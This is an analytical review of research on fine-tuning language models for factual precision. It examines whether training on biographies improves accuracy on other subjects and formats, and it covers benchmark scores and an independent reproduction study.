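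FAVA consists of 100 prompts that ask for long answers on mixed subjects, such as an explanation of the company Hypermarcas that includes its industry and key person. They come from a set of 200 that Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. That set draws equally on four sources: questions that people put to an open chatbot project, a collection of written instructions, the researchers' own prompts, and requests that a template generated from a database. Human annotators found at least one error in 70% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the full set, so the model had much room to improve. Yuan and colleagues scored answers to the 100 prompts with FActScore, as they did the biographies.

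FPQA tests whether a model notices a false assumption in a question. One example asks why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his prize was for 1921. The method comes from *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, an earlier paper with the same lead author. In it, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked a model about each fact directly and kept only the facts it got right, so a wrong answer to the misleading question does not come from ignorance of the fact. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true fact, in this case the year 1921.

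This rule makes automatic scoring easier, but it doesn't measure factual precision. "He won it for explaining the photoelectric effect" contains nothing false and could get full marks on FActScore, but it would count as wrong on FPQA because it doesn't mention 1921. Scores also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a companion set about films, Llama-2-13B-Chat correctly answered 52% of the questions about why a film came out in a given (wrong) year, but under 1% of those about who its main characters were.

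KUQA consists of short-answer questions, such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?" They come from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test whether a model can be made to forget famous people. It covers 200 people and, for comparison, topics linked from their Wikipedia pages, such as the films based on Stephen King's books.

### What happened to the scores

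The table gives the results for DPO, the method that Tian and colleagues used, and for RSO on Llama-3, which had the largest average fall. The biography and FAVA scores measure factual precision, and the FPQA and KUQA scores measure accuracy.

| Model | Biographies | FAVA | FPQA | KUQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% | 58.4% |
| after DPO | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
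| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| after DPO | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| after RSO | 89.8% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

Yuan, Chen and colleagues write in the abstract of both their preprint and the version published in 2025 that performance outside biographies "either increases minimally or decreases". This is a fair description of Llama-3 but not of Llama-2. Under all five algorithms, Llama-2's FPQA score rose by between 11 and 21 points, and its average over the three unfamiliar tests rose by about four to five points. The main text has a chart only for Llama-3, and the Llama-2 chart is in an appendix.

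The introduction also mentions a maximum drop of 8.47%, which matches the fall in Llama-3's average score after RSO, from 78.18% to 69.71%. That average includes the biography test. The largest drop on any one test was almost 36 points, on FPQA, about four times as large as the drop in the average. The average of the other three tests rose slightly.

The results on FAVA follow those on biographies fairly closely. Precision on FAVA rose in nine of the ten training runs, by up to four points. The exception was IPO on Llama-3, which also lowered precision on biographies, from 86.4% to 82.8%, so there was no gain to carry over. For both models, DPO increased the number of true claims per FAVA answer and reduced the number of false ones. Llama-3 went from 27.0 true and 12.0 false claims per answer to 29.2 and 10.8, so its higher precision didn't come from writing less.

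Yuan and colleagues give no confidence intervals either. The same rough calculation as before gives a 95% interval of −0.4 to 4.4 points for DPO's gain on FAVA with Llama-2, and 1.2 to 5.2 points with Llama-3. The rises in nine of the ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five runs on each model used the same training pairs and all ten used the same 100 prompts.

KUQA scores fell in all ten runs. Most fell by between three and seven points, but two fell by less than one point, and Llama-3's score fell by 18 points when it was trained with IPO.

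### Comparing the gains in the two experiments

The gain on FAVA after DPO was 38% of the gain on biographies for Llama-2 and 57% for Llama-3. These figures are not comparable to the one third from the medical test, which compares biography training with medical training on the same medical questions. Yuan and colleagues never trained a model on questions like FAVA's, so nobody knows how much such training would have improved the results.

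One way to compare the two experiments is by the share of the original errors that biography training removed. The error rate here is 100% minus factual precision.

| Model and experiment | Error rate on biographies | Error rate on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Tian and colleagues | 22.6% to 17.9% (down 21%) | medical: 38.1% to 36.5% (down 4%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yuan and colleagues | 17.9% to 12.7% (down 29%) | FAVA: 39.6% to 37.6% (down 5%) |
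| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yuan and colleagues | 13.6% to 8.1% (down 41%) | FAVA: 30.9% to 27.7% (down 10%) |

In each row, the share of errors that the training removed was four to six times as large for biographies as for other subjects. The training therefore helped less on the subjects where the models had made far more errors to begin with. Some of the gap may come from the scorer, if its source leaves out more true claims about other subjects than about people.

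### Whether the short questions were about people

If KUQA's questions are mostly about films and books, the fall in accuracy could be another failure of the training to carry over to new subjects. If they are mostly about people, the training covered that subject, so the change in the form of the answer is the likelier cause.

Yuan and colleagues describe KUQA as covering "particular entities and their neighbours" but do not say how many of its 946 questions fall in each group. In the full benchmark by Jin and colleagues, 2,879 of the questions in this style are about the 200 people and 5,533 are about linked topics, so only about a third of a random sample would be about the people. Llama-3's scores before training weakly suggest that the share in KUQA is higher. The model scored 74.3% on KUQA, while Jin and colleagues report 76.4% on questions about the people and 85.3% on those about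 linked topics. It should have scored higher on KUQA if most of the questions were about linked topics, though the two papers may have prompted it differently.

Even the linked topics are often closely related to people. The answer to "Who directed the film 'The Shawshank Redemption'?", for example, could easily appear in a biography of the director. The training names and the 200 people also come from YouGov lists, so some KUQA questions may concern people whose biographies the models had just trained on. KUQA therefore differs greatly from the training task in format, but only slightly, and to an uncertain degree, in subject.

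The design of KUQA makes a drop in score more likely, at least for Llama-3. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the base version of Llama-3 8B had answered correctly, so a change in how the model answers is more likely to make a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. This cannot fully explain the drop, because Llama-2's score also fell, and its answers were not used to select the questions.

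The scoring may also penalise brevity, so a model that became terser could lose points without becoming less accurate. Jin and colleagues use a recall measure that gives partial credit for each word of the expected answer, in the right order. If the expected answer is "Andy Dufresne", the reply "Dufresne" gets half the credit, while a reply with the full name and three unnecessary sentences gets all of it. The KUQA scores also appear to include partial credit, because 74.29%, for example, does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 946.

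The FPQA scores suggest that the models may have been tested only on questions about prizes. Yuan and colleagues list 986 questions without saying how many are about prizes and how many are about films. Every answer is either right or wrong, so each score must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Most of the published scores are impossible with 986 questions, but all twelve (two before training and ten after) fit 948 to within a hundredth of a point. For example, Llama-3's 82.91% is 786 out of 948, and its 56.01% after DPO is 531 out of 948. The set built for Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Whispers that Shake Foundations* has 948 prize questions.

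So FPQA very probably consists entirely of questions about people and their prizes. Its 948 questions are four wordings each of 237 facts, so they provide less evidence than 948 independent questions would. Even so, a fall of 27 or 36 points is much too large to be due to chance.

Neither paper explains why the two models moved in opposite directions on FPQA. Llama-2 started at 23% and ended between 34% and 44%, depending on the algorithm. Llama-3 started at 83% and ended between 47% and 66% with every algorithm except IPO. Biography training may have changed how often the models mention the year of a prize, which would alter the score whether or not they had become better at noticing false assumptions. Testing this would require reading the answers.

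### The results by subject and format

The table below arranges the DPO results by what changed between training and test. Where Yuan and colleagues report two figures, the first is for Llama-2 and the second for Llama-3.

| Test | Subject | Form of answer | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of new people | same | same | +4.7 (Tian and colleagues); +5.2 and +5.6 (Yuan and colleagues) |
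| FPQA | same, very probably | a correction of the question | +13.2 and −26.9 |
| KUQA | people and topics linked to them | a few words | −3.0 and −4.1 |
| FAVA | mixed | long, sometimes an overview | +2.0 and +3.2 |
| Medical questions | different | a paragraph on one aspect | +1.6 |

A point of precision is not equivalent to a point of accuracy, so the sizes of the changes can be compared only within the same kind of test, but their directions can be compared across tests. Long answers improved a little even on unfamiliar subjects, while results for short or corrective answers about people were mixed or negative. The opposite pattern would be more likely if subject were the main obstacle, so the form of the answer seems to matter at least as much as the subject.

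Another set of runs by Yuan and colleagues supports this reading. As a control for a different method, which trains on single facts taken from the biographies, they added preference pairs built from trivia questions about the same famous people. Each question was about one fact that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. With these pairs added, KUQA scores ended two to eight points above the untrained model's in all ten runs.

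| KUQA score | Before training | Biographies only (DPO) | Biographies and trivia (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68.1% | 65.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.9% |

Training on short questions about the same people is therefore enough to avoid the drop in scores on short questions. It is unclear whether the trivia pairs helped because of their form or because they taught the models the right answers to particular questions, some of which may resemble KUQA's. The trivia pairs did not eliminate the drop on FPQA, where all five Llama-3 models still scored below the untrained one. After RSO, the FPQA score was 37.5% with the trivia pairs, lower than without them.

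### More pairs and clearer pairs

The gains outside biographies were small. To test whether more training data would increase them, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different numbers of biography pairs. Precision on biographies and FAVA quickly peaked, and accuracy on KUQA fell sharply as the number of pairs grew.

This decline is evidence that the training itself makes short answers less accurate. A single drop of three points could be chance variation in one run, but a chance drop would not be expected to grow with the amount of training. The decline also suggests a practical limit on how many biographies developers should add, since going beyond a certain point reduced accuracy on short questions without improving the long answers.

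Yuan and colleagues also tested whether models learn more from pairs with a wider gap in factual precision. They sorted the pairs into three groups, with gaps of up to 10 percentage points, 10 to 20, and more than 20. They then trained Llama-2 on each group separately, using equal numbers of pairs, and on a mixture. With DPO, the middle group gave the best results on the unfamiliar tests.

The weak result for the narrowest gaps makes sense because the fact-checker's mistakes most easily reverse those pairs. The result for the widest gaps is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the scores measure agreement with Wikipedia, which may have little to do with what the model knows, so a wider gap does not necessarily teach the model more. Biographies with very different scores may also differ in length or style, and the model may learn those differences instead. The paper presents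 these results only as charts for a single small model, which is weak evidence for a rule about which pairs to use.

### The test that is missing

Neither experiment changed the subject while keeping the format fixed, for example by asking for similar paragraphs about treaties, diseases or machines. The Hypermarcas prompt comes close, since it asks for an overview of a company, which is similar to a biography. Prompts of this type make up a quarter of the set by Mishra and colleagues, so a sample of 100 would contain about 25. But Yuan and colleagues report only one FAVA score for all subjects and formats.

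Neither experiment gives separate results for history or technology. The full FAVA set includes historical questions, such as how long the Revolutionary War lasted, but in the combined score a gain on history could offset a loss on technology, or the reverse. Medicine is the only subject outside biographies with a separate result, which is based on 100 answers from one model with seven billion parameters.

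## Models trained on other subjects or on a mixture

Most groups that train models for accuracy use questions on many subjects. Their models usually become more accurate on both biographies and other long answers. Because the training already covered the other subjects, these results don't show whether a model trained only on biographies would improve elsewhere. They do show how much improvement is possible on each kind of question. In one recent study, the training questions were mostly not about people, but accuracy improved most on biographies.

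### From questions on many topics to biographies

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions with Mask-DPO, which does not reward false sentences or penalize true ones. The trained model then wrote biographies of the 183 people from the original FActScore study. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

| Model | True claims | False claims | Precision (FActScore) |
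|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| after FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| after Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for comparison | 23.6 | 31.6 | 40.5% |

Mask-DPO raised precision by nine points, to just below that of a model nearly nine times as large. But it also cut the number of claims per biography from 48 to 27, removing 52% of the false claims and 28% of the true ones. The larger model's biographies contained almost twice as many true claims.

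The claims the model dropped were false more often than average. If it had dropped 43% of its claims at random, it would have kept about 9.5 true and 17.9 false ones, and its precision would not have changed. Instead, it kept 12.2 true and 15.2 false ones. The model may have learned which details are doubtful, or it may simply have learned to stop earlier. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography are less accurate than those near the beginning, so stopping earlier would also raise precision.

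On questions like those used in training, true claims per answer barely changed, from 5.95 to 5.90 as measured by FActScore, while false claims fell from 21.3 to 18.6. The model therefore lost true details mainly on biographies, which it had not been trained to write.

FactTune achieved 84% of Mask-DPO's gain in precision and lost only 5% of the true claims, so many readers might prefer its biographies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask, because FactTune's training pairs were selected with FActScore and Mask-DPO's with the ANAH-v2 model. FactTune may also have had an advantage on this test, since FActScore was also used to grade the biographies.

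### Whether the training questions included people

Gu and colleagues call the biography test out-of-domain, and none of its prompts appear in the training set. But the training questions come from the dataset in *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which covers locations, people, events and things. That dataset extends the one in *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which took some of its topics from a ranking of influential people and includes the question "What were Omar Khayyam's notable contributions to mathematics?"

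The model had therefore very probably been trained on many questions about people before it wrote the biographies. The test covered different individuals and required an account of a whole life instead of one aspect of a topic, but the subject was only partly new. This makes it closer to a test of a new format for writing about people than a test of a new subject.

Even so, the gain extended beyond the trained form of answer. Precision, as measured by FActScore, rose by 9.1 points on biographies and by 6.1 on the held-out questions that resembled the training set. In the biography-only experiments, by contrast, the trained format improved far more than any other. A varied training set may make the improvement depend less on one format, but FActScore may also be less sensitive on the held-out questions, where the untrained model scored only 19.4%.

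Gu and colleagues also ran tests that have little to do with long factual answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the score rose from 26.8% to 31.8%. These scores correspond to 53 and 63 correct answers out of 198, a difference that could easily be chance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 52.7% to 47.7%. The paper calls this a slight decrease, but it is as large as the gain on GPQA.

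### More topics or more questions about each topic

The same study tested whether it is better to add topics or to ask more about the topics already in the set. The score in this table is the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled correct in answers to the 177 held-out questions.

| Number of training questions | Fewer topics, three questions on each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions on each |
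|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question) |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions) |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% (three questions) |

Models trained on 2,682 questions scored four points higher when the questions covered every topic once than when they covered a third of the topics three times. With twice as many questions, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since two models trained on random groups of topics in another of the experiments differed by only half a point.

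The paper emphasises that scores rose faster when topics were added (by 6.5 and then 6.0 points) than when questions were added (by 4.0 and then 4.5). Both series end with the same training set, and therefore the same score, so the one that starts lower has to rise faster. Its faster rise is not evidence separate from its lower starting score.

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, scores were still rising when the training data ran out, whereas precision peaked early when Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs. This may be because models learn more from questions on new topics than from more requests for biographies. However, the two experiments used different models, loss functions and scorers, and Gu and colleagues measured the effect of adding data only on questions like those in training.

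The finding is also weaker evidence about biographies than it seems, because a topic in this dataset is usually a single entity, such as one person or one place. The 288 people in Tian and colleagues' training set would count as 288 topics, so a set of biographies can be as broad as any other. The experiment varied the number of entities but not the number of categories, so it doesn't show whether a developer with 288 biographies should add 288 more people or 288 treaties.

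### FLAME: accuracy training inside a general assistant

Lin and colleagues trained a much larger model, Llama-2 70B, to be a general assistant. They started with 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and added 20,000 that a chatbot had written. The model itself sorted the instructions by whether a good answer requires facts, as it does for "Please give me a brief history of coffee" but not for "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon." It classified 1,013 of the Open Assistant instructions as requiring facts.

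FLAME treats factual instructions differently at both stages of training. During SFT, the model imitates human answers unless the instruction requires facts, in which case it imitates answers it wrote itself before any fine-tuning. During DPO, it learns from 18,603 pairs ranked by helpfulness and another 4,211 ranked by factual precision.

The researchers tested the models on biographies of the same 183 people, 141 prompts from FAVA, and Alpaca Fact, a set of 241 factual instructions taken from a general test of assistants. The first table below gives precision, and the second gives the average number of true and false claims per answer. The win rate is the percentage of a model's answers on the general test that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of the ordinary assistant in the second row.

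| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, then factual pairs | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% | 51.2% |

| True / false claims | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
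| Ordinary SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, then factual pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| FLAME | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

FLAME's precision was 5.6 points higher than the ordinary assistant's on biographies, 7.1 higher on Alpaca Fact and 6.0 higher on FAVA. It made slightly more true claims on all three tests and between 17% and 26% fewer false ones, so shorter answers do not explain the improvement. It was no less helpful. Training on factual pairs alone also improved precision on all three tests, but the judge then preferred the ordinary assistant's answers more often.

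The two stages of FLAME improved scores on different tests. Another model in the paper combined FLAME's fine-tuning with only helpfulness preference pairs, so the gain from each stage can be estimated separately.

| Source of the gain, in points | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own factual answers | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Adding factual pairs to DPO | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
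| Total | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

The factual pairs, the part most like FactTune, helped least on biographies. This fits the biography-only experiments, where training helped most on prompts like those in the training set. The FLAME instructions were varied requests from users, which are more like Alpaca Fact than like 183 identical requests for a biography. Some of FAVA's prompts come from Open Assistant, the source of FLAME's first instructions, so FAVA does not test an entirely unfamiliar kind of question.

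FLAME's improvement is measured against an assistant that had become less accurate in training. Before any fine-tuning, and with five example biographies in its prompt, the same Llama-2 model wrote biographies in which 53.1% of the claims were true, a higher share than any of the fine-tuned versions achieved. It wrote only 15.3 true claims per biography, compared with FLAME's 25.9, but also only 13.5 false ones. On this test, FLAME recovered about half of the precision lost in ordinary assistant training.

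Lin and colleagues also trained models without sorting the instructions, to test whether that step matters. Skipping it in fine-tuning lowered precision on biographies from 49.5% to 48.4% and made answers less helpful. In DPO, drawing factual pairs from all instructions raised precision from 45.0% to 46.8% but reduced helpfulness, with the win rate falling from 51.7% to 46.8%. Sorting therefore mainly protects helpfulness during DPO, a weaker result than the introduction's description of it as "the key to factual alignment". The researchers report this comparison only for biographies, so the effect of sorting on accuracy in other subjects is unknown.

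Another test was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Adding factual pairs raised the scores, but these measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with reference answers. Ordinary DPO raised one of the two overlap scores and lowered the other, probably because it changed the length of the answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models repeated fewer misconceptions.

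### OLAPH: training within medicine

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, trained five models of about seven billion parameters each to answer patients' questions, such as one about the antidepressant Lexapro. They assembled five collections of 100 to 3,077 questions each. For each test they held out one collection and trained on the others, so the test questions came from a new source but were still about medicine.

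Each model wrote six answers to a question, and a program ranked them by a mixture of wording, similarity of meaning and factuality. The factuality score is based on a list of statements that comes with each question, so it does not cover every claim in the answer. The list has "must have" statements, which a medically accurate answer has to include, and "nice to have" statements, which are optional. The score is the percentage of must-have statements that the answer supports minus the percentage of all listed statements that it contradicts, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

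After one round of training, this score rose in all 25 combinations of model and collection, by 9 to 116 points. Llama-2's score, for example, rose from 16.1 to 42.3 on the LiveQA collection and from 24.8 to 36.4 on the HealthSearchQA collection. Some of the biomedical models started below zero, which made very large gains possible.

These gains are not comparable to gains in factual precision. An answer that covers every must-have statement but also invents a side effect could still score 100, as long as the invention contradicts nothing on the list. GPT-4 also wrote most of the statements, as well as the reference answers for the two collections that had no expert answers, so the models may partly have learned to include what GPT-4 would include. As a check, Jeong and colleagues used FActScore, which had played no part in training, to score answers to 201 questions from one collection.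 The scores dropped after supervised fine-tuning, then rose well above the starting point over three rounds of DPO.

The study's main experiments tested models only on medicine. They show that training for accuracy on one set of patients' questions can improve accuracy on another, but not whether the trained models would write better biographies or answer historical questions more accurately.

### Reinforcement learning on mixed questions, 2025 and 2026

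Most newer methods use online reinforcement learning with training questions on many subjects. Chen and colleagues used Llama 4 to write 7,000 questions that resembled both real chatbot conversations and the fact-seeking questions of LongFact, a test of long answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these questions, using 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. These are the results for each test, with VeriScore as the fact-checker.

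| Test | Precision before and after | Share of errors removed | True claims before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 29% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 49% | 36.8 → 37.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 43% | 30.7 → 30.8 |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 49% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Factory, hard questions | 22.2% → 54.8% | 42% | 7.8 → 20.2 |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3% → 77.1% | 51% | 28.3 → 34.3 |

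Factory contains difficult questions that people have checked, and FactBench takes its questions from real conversations with chatbots. The gain of 21 points on biographies is typical of the six tests, but training removed a smaller share of the errors on biographies than on any other test. This may be because the biography set includes obscure people. A small model knows little about them, and training can teach it to leave out a doubtful birth date but can't supply the correct one.

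The number of true claims rose or held steady on every test, so this gain did not come from saying less. LongFact is a less independent test than the others, because questions from a separate part of it served as examples for the training prompts. The design of the training set also did not exclude questions about people. In an early experiment, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then filling its answer with true statements about immigration law.

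Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters using dual-fact alignment. The original model first writes eight answers to each question, and a program checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist. During training, the model is rewarded for covering the checklist without contradicting it, while a second model estimates whether the answer's claims are true. There is therefore no need to search for evidence during reinforcement learning.

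The training questions were ELI5 forum questions, new questions in the style of LongFact, and questions based on Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia questions very likely covered people, since many Wikipedia articles are about them. The tests were biographies, LongFact, Factory and LongWiki, whose questions are also based on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues report the best balance of precision and recall across these tests. In their comparison, rewarding FActScore alone raised precision but made answers cover fewer of the relevant facts.

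*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the least emphasis on people in training. The researchers trained models on 5,000 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, mostly of how or why something happens. They used VeriScore to label each step in a model's written reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 to rewrite the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps supported. They then trained the model to imitate both the labels and the more cautious answers, a method the paper calls calibration-aware generation.

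The researchers compared this with their own run of binary retrieval-augmented reward, a rival method that gives an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved evidence. The scores below combine precision with the number of supported claims, so a model that only wrote less would lose points.

| Model | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | FactBench | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 48.2 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 69.0 | 54.2 |
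| binary reward | 55.7 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 61.0 |
| calibration-aware generation | 61.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 43.5 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 69.0 |
| binary reward | 46.5 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 68.5 |
| calibration-aware generation | 54.7 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 71.3 |

Calibration-aware generation raised scores on biographies more than on any other test, by 12.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.2 for Qwen3-14B. Two smaller Qwen3 models also gained the most on biographies, by 3.8 and 9.8 points. The improvement of "up to 13%" in the abstract matches Llama's gain on biographies. The average gain on the other four tests ranged from 1.9 to 9.6 points. Biographies had the lowest initial scores, so they also had more room for improvement.

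The binary reward had much less consistent effects. It raised Llama's scores on all five tests. On Qwen3-14B, it raised the scores on biographies and FAVA, barely changed the Alpaca Fact score and slightly lowered the other two. On the smallest Qwen3 model, it lowered the biography score by 2.8 points. Luo and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method, so these figures may understate how well the binary reward can work.

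Scores from different studies are not comparable, even for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's biographies scored 30.3 before training in the Mask-DPO study, 25.9 in the study by Chen and colleagues and 48.2 here. The first two figures measure precision, but with different fact-checkers. The third also includes the amount of information, and was measured after the model had some initial training in written reasoning.

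### Why success with a mixture does not show transfer from biographies

A model that improves after training on biographies, medical questions and historical questions may have learned one general habit of leaving out doubtful details, or a separate habit for each kind of question. Either would produce the same success after mixed training. Distinguishing them requires a model trained only on biographies, whose medical and historical answers would improve if the habit were general but stay the same if it were specific to biographies.

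Improvement after mixed training does little to show whether a model has learned a general habit or separate habits for each subject. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that both explanations give a 90% chance of improvement after mixed training. Observing the improvement multiplies the odds of a general habit by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged, as would any result that both explanations predict equally well. Now suppose that a general habit gives an 80% chance of better historical answers after biography-only training, and separate habits give a 20% chance. An improvement in that experiment would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

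The ELI5 result is more informative than most of the others. If models learned separate habits for each subject, training on explanations of how things work should not help much with biographies, so the result suggests that at least part of what they learn is general. But the transfer was from varied questions to biographies, and the opposite direction may be harder. A model trained on nearly identical requests for biographies can do well by learning what biographies should leave out, while one trained on thousands of differently worded questions has to learn something that works for all of them. The ELI5 method also trains the model to label its own reasoning as reliable or unreliable, which FactTune's preference pairs don't teach directly.

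The ANAH questions would allow a more direct test because their topics are sorted into people, places, events and things. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on questions about people and another on the same number of questions from all four categories, then test both on places, events and things. If the first copy improved almost as much as the second, a general habit would be the better explanation. None of these studies reports that comparison.

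## What independent reproduction found

Most results so far come from groups that tested their own methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods published by other groups. They tested each one in a setup as close as possible to the original, then tested all five on the same model and questions. They did not fully reproduce the published results of any method. On the shared questions, none of the methods made the model substantially more accurate than it had been before training.

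The five are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the online reward for precision, detail and relevance by Chen and colleagues, which the study calls FactGRPO. FactTune is not among them, and none of the five trains only on biographies. The study therefore tests whether accuracy gains are real, but not whether they carry over from people to other subjects.

### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, trained models to write long answers that are both accurate and detailed. Their measure, F1@K, combines the two:

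P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Oskeld's biography had seven supported claims out of ten, so with K at 20 it would get P = 0.70, R = 0.35 and F1 = 0.47. Huang and Chen set K to 100. They marked an answer as good if its F1@100 was above 0.75, and a sentence as good only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. They then trained on both kinds of label with an extended version of KTO. The factual questions covered 38 topics, and the training also included UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers.

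FactAlign raised the F1@100 of gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of this gain came from longer answers. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. An answer with 135 claims at the old precision would score about 87. On biographies, FActScore rose from 57.0% to 59.8% for gemma-2b and from 55.0% to 62.8% for Llama-3-8B.

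In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with seven billion parameters, using a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Smaller terms reward the right format and accurate claims in the written reasoning. If a model answers and has probability p of being right, its average reward from the main term is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This is less than the +1 for refusing when p is below two thirds.

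In the published results, one model's error rate on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training. Its refusal rate rose by the same 20.3 points, so the number of correct answers stayed at five.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained on short questions in *FAITH*. A model answers each question six times, and a program uses the answers' correctness and consistency to describe whether the model knows the fact and expresses it reliably. The description goes into the prompt and affects the reward. A separate model then corrects the final answer using passages from Wikipedia.

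### Rebuilding the methods in their original setups

The table compares published changes with those that Amatya and colleagues measured, in points.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with the ordinary assistant | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, F1@100, released Llama-3-8B version | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, F1@100, gemma-2b retrained without general data | −0.4 | −2.6 |
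| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy on answered questions, released version | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH without the correction step, precision on short questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, FLAME scored 54.2 on biographies and the ordinary assistant scored 51.6. This 2.6-point advantage is less than half the published 5.6 points (47.9 compared with 42.3). Amatya and colleagues still count the result as reproduced because FLAME's score was higher than the published one. FLAME's advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning alone was only 0.3 points. Compared with the ordinary assistant, FLAME was 2.5 points ahead on Alpaca Fact and 0.6 points behind on FAVA, where Lin and colleagues had reported gains of 7.1 and 6.0.

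Independent reproduction did not confirm the claim that FLAME leaves helpfulness unharmed. A GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary assistant's in 37.7% of cases, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the original judge, so the reproduction used substitutes, which may explain part of the difference.

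The released FactAlign model gave the clearest positive result. On 190 prompts, its answers averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it started from. The 95% interval for the gain in F1@100 runs from 1.3 to 4.2 points. The gain was similar when Amatya and colleagues checked the claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results.

When Amatya and colleagues trained gemma-2b with FactAlign but without the general data, its score fell from 42.8 to 40.1. Huang and Chen had seen a similar failure when they left out the general data. Their model's precision fell from 77.4% to 65.7%, and it often repeated itself. The general data alone raised F1@100 to 68.9, and combining it with the factual questions raised it to 77.1 after one round of training. The factual questions therefore helped, but only alongside varied data. Amatya and colleagues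 did not retrain the model with the general data, so the evidence that it would have made the method work comes from Huang and Chen's paper.

This matters for transfer because a set of biographies is even narrower than FactAlign's 38 topics. General data is not always necessary, since training only on biographies improved biographies in other experiments, but without general data a method can fail even on the kind of question it was trained on.

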